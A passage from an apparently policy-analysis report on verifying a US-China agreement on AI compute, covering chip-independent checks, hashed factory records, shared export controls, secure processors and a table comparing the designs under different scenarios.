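American interest in building such tools has grown. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has discussed the tools with the White House.

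Cooperation with China has so far consisted mostly of research and talks. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) bring Chinese and Western researchers together in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* to study what the two countries could verify. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with Brookings since 2019. Publications from the talks include three reports on terminology. The talks could help scientists find partners, but they are not a programme for building and testing equipment.

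Chip-independent checks do not help find undeclared data centres, and Cankaya and colleagues state that undeclared computing is outside the scope of their gateway. Yet substitution does the most damage when the chips are hidden. Better monitoring of known sites might even give a cheat more reason to use secret ones.

Hashes might also help a little here. Chinese factories could hash their production records each month and publish only the hashes. If a treaty were later signed, inspectors could ask for the records and confirm that nobody had changed them since. The factories could still falsify records before hashing them, but they would have to do so years in advance, without knowing what other evidence inspectors would compare them with.

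### Export controls inside an agreement

Members of a treaty could keep export controls and run them jointly against countries outside it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that an international body decide which countries and companies may buy which chips, while each member enforces the rules at its own borders. The proposal is modeled on the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on common lists of military and dual-use goods to control. A member that broke the rules could lose its right to export or its access to chip-design software.

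Scher and Thiergart point out that shared controls would help verification by limiting how many countries hold large numbers of chips. Sharing controls would also give China a reason to help enforce rules it now tries to get around. As a member, it would have a say in those rules and an interest in keeping chips from outsiders.

In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply chains from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). The partners might later admit China, but they would first have to change the group's purpose.

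A member could also break away after building up its own chip industry, as Scher and colleagues fear. Cutting off its imports would do little at first, because it would still have the chips it had declared. A tenth of the computing power China is likely to have at the end of 2026 could perform 10^27 operations in about six weeks.

Beijing has as much reason to worry that Washington would leave an agreement as the reverse. The United States and its allies control far more of the supply chain, so Washington would lose less by leaving and could cut China off again. An agreement that relied only on the threat of lost supplies would therefore bind China more tightly than the United States. Physical measures, such as moving chips to sites where both sides have guards, would bind the two countries more equally.

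### How the designs hold up

The designs perform differently depending on how fast Chinese factories grow and whether the two governments ever sign anything.

| Design | China builds chips slowly | China builds chips quickly | No treaty ever comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment controls with limited chip sales | Few Chinese chips to count, mainly because of the equipment controls | Sales would have to reach millions a year to keep most computing power foreign-designed | The equipment controls still slow China, but the chips sold have helped it |
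| Conditional exports | The offer stays attractive for several years | China has little reason to accept, though checks elsewhere remain useful | The checks still help to catch smugglers |
| Secure processors (flexHEGs) | Engineers may have time to develop them before the older stock grows large | They help only if Huawei fits them, and many older chips lack them | Much of the development cost brings little return |
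| Checks that work on any chip | Good coverage of declared sites, with few chips to hide | The same coverage of declared sites, with many more chips to hide | The cost is small, and controls can continue meanwhile |
| Export controls shared by members | Members can cut off anyone who leaves | China could leave and supply itself | They never begin, though allies can still coordinate |

If the forecast is wrong, the United States loses the least with chip-independent checks, because they cost little and do not depend on Chinese firms buying American chips. But they cannot replace equipment controls, which limit how many chips could be hidden. The United States can use both without deciding now whether it will ever want a treaty.

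Some of the choices would be hard to undo. Chips already sold soon become outdated, but chipmaking machines last, and engineers keep what they learn from using them. Relaxing the memory controls for even a few months could also have lasting effects, because buyers could stockpile high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as Huawei did before the 2024 restrictions.

Lifting a chip ban may not bring Chinese customers back, as happened with the H200. If the United States first uses location checks to enforce its own export controls, it may be hard to present them to Beijing as neutral. Delay matters most for secure processors, because inspectors will need another way to track every chip that ships without one.

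Missing production records may be impossible to replace. If Huawei's factories keep no reliable count of the chips they make in 2027, inspectors under a treaty signed in 2030 would have to estimate the total from whatever records of silicon, memory and electricity survived.
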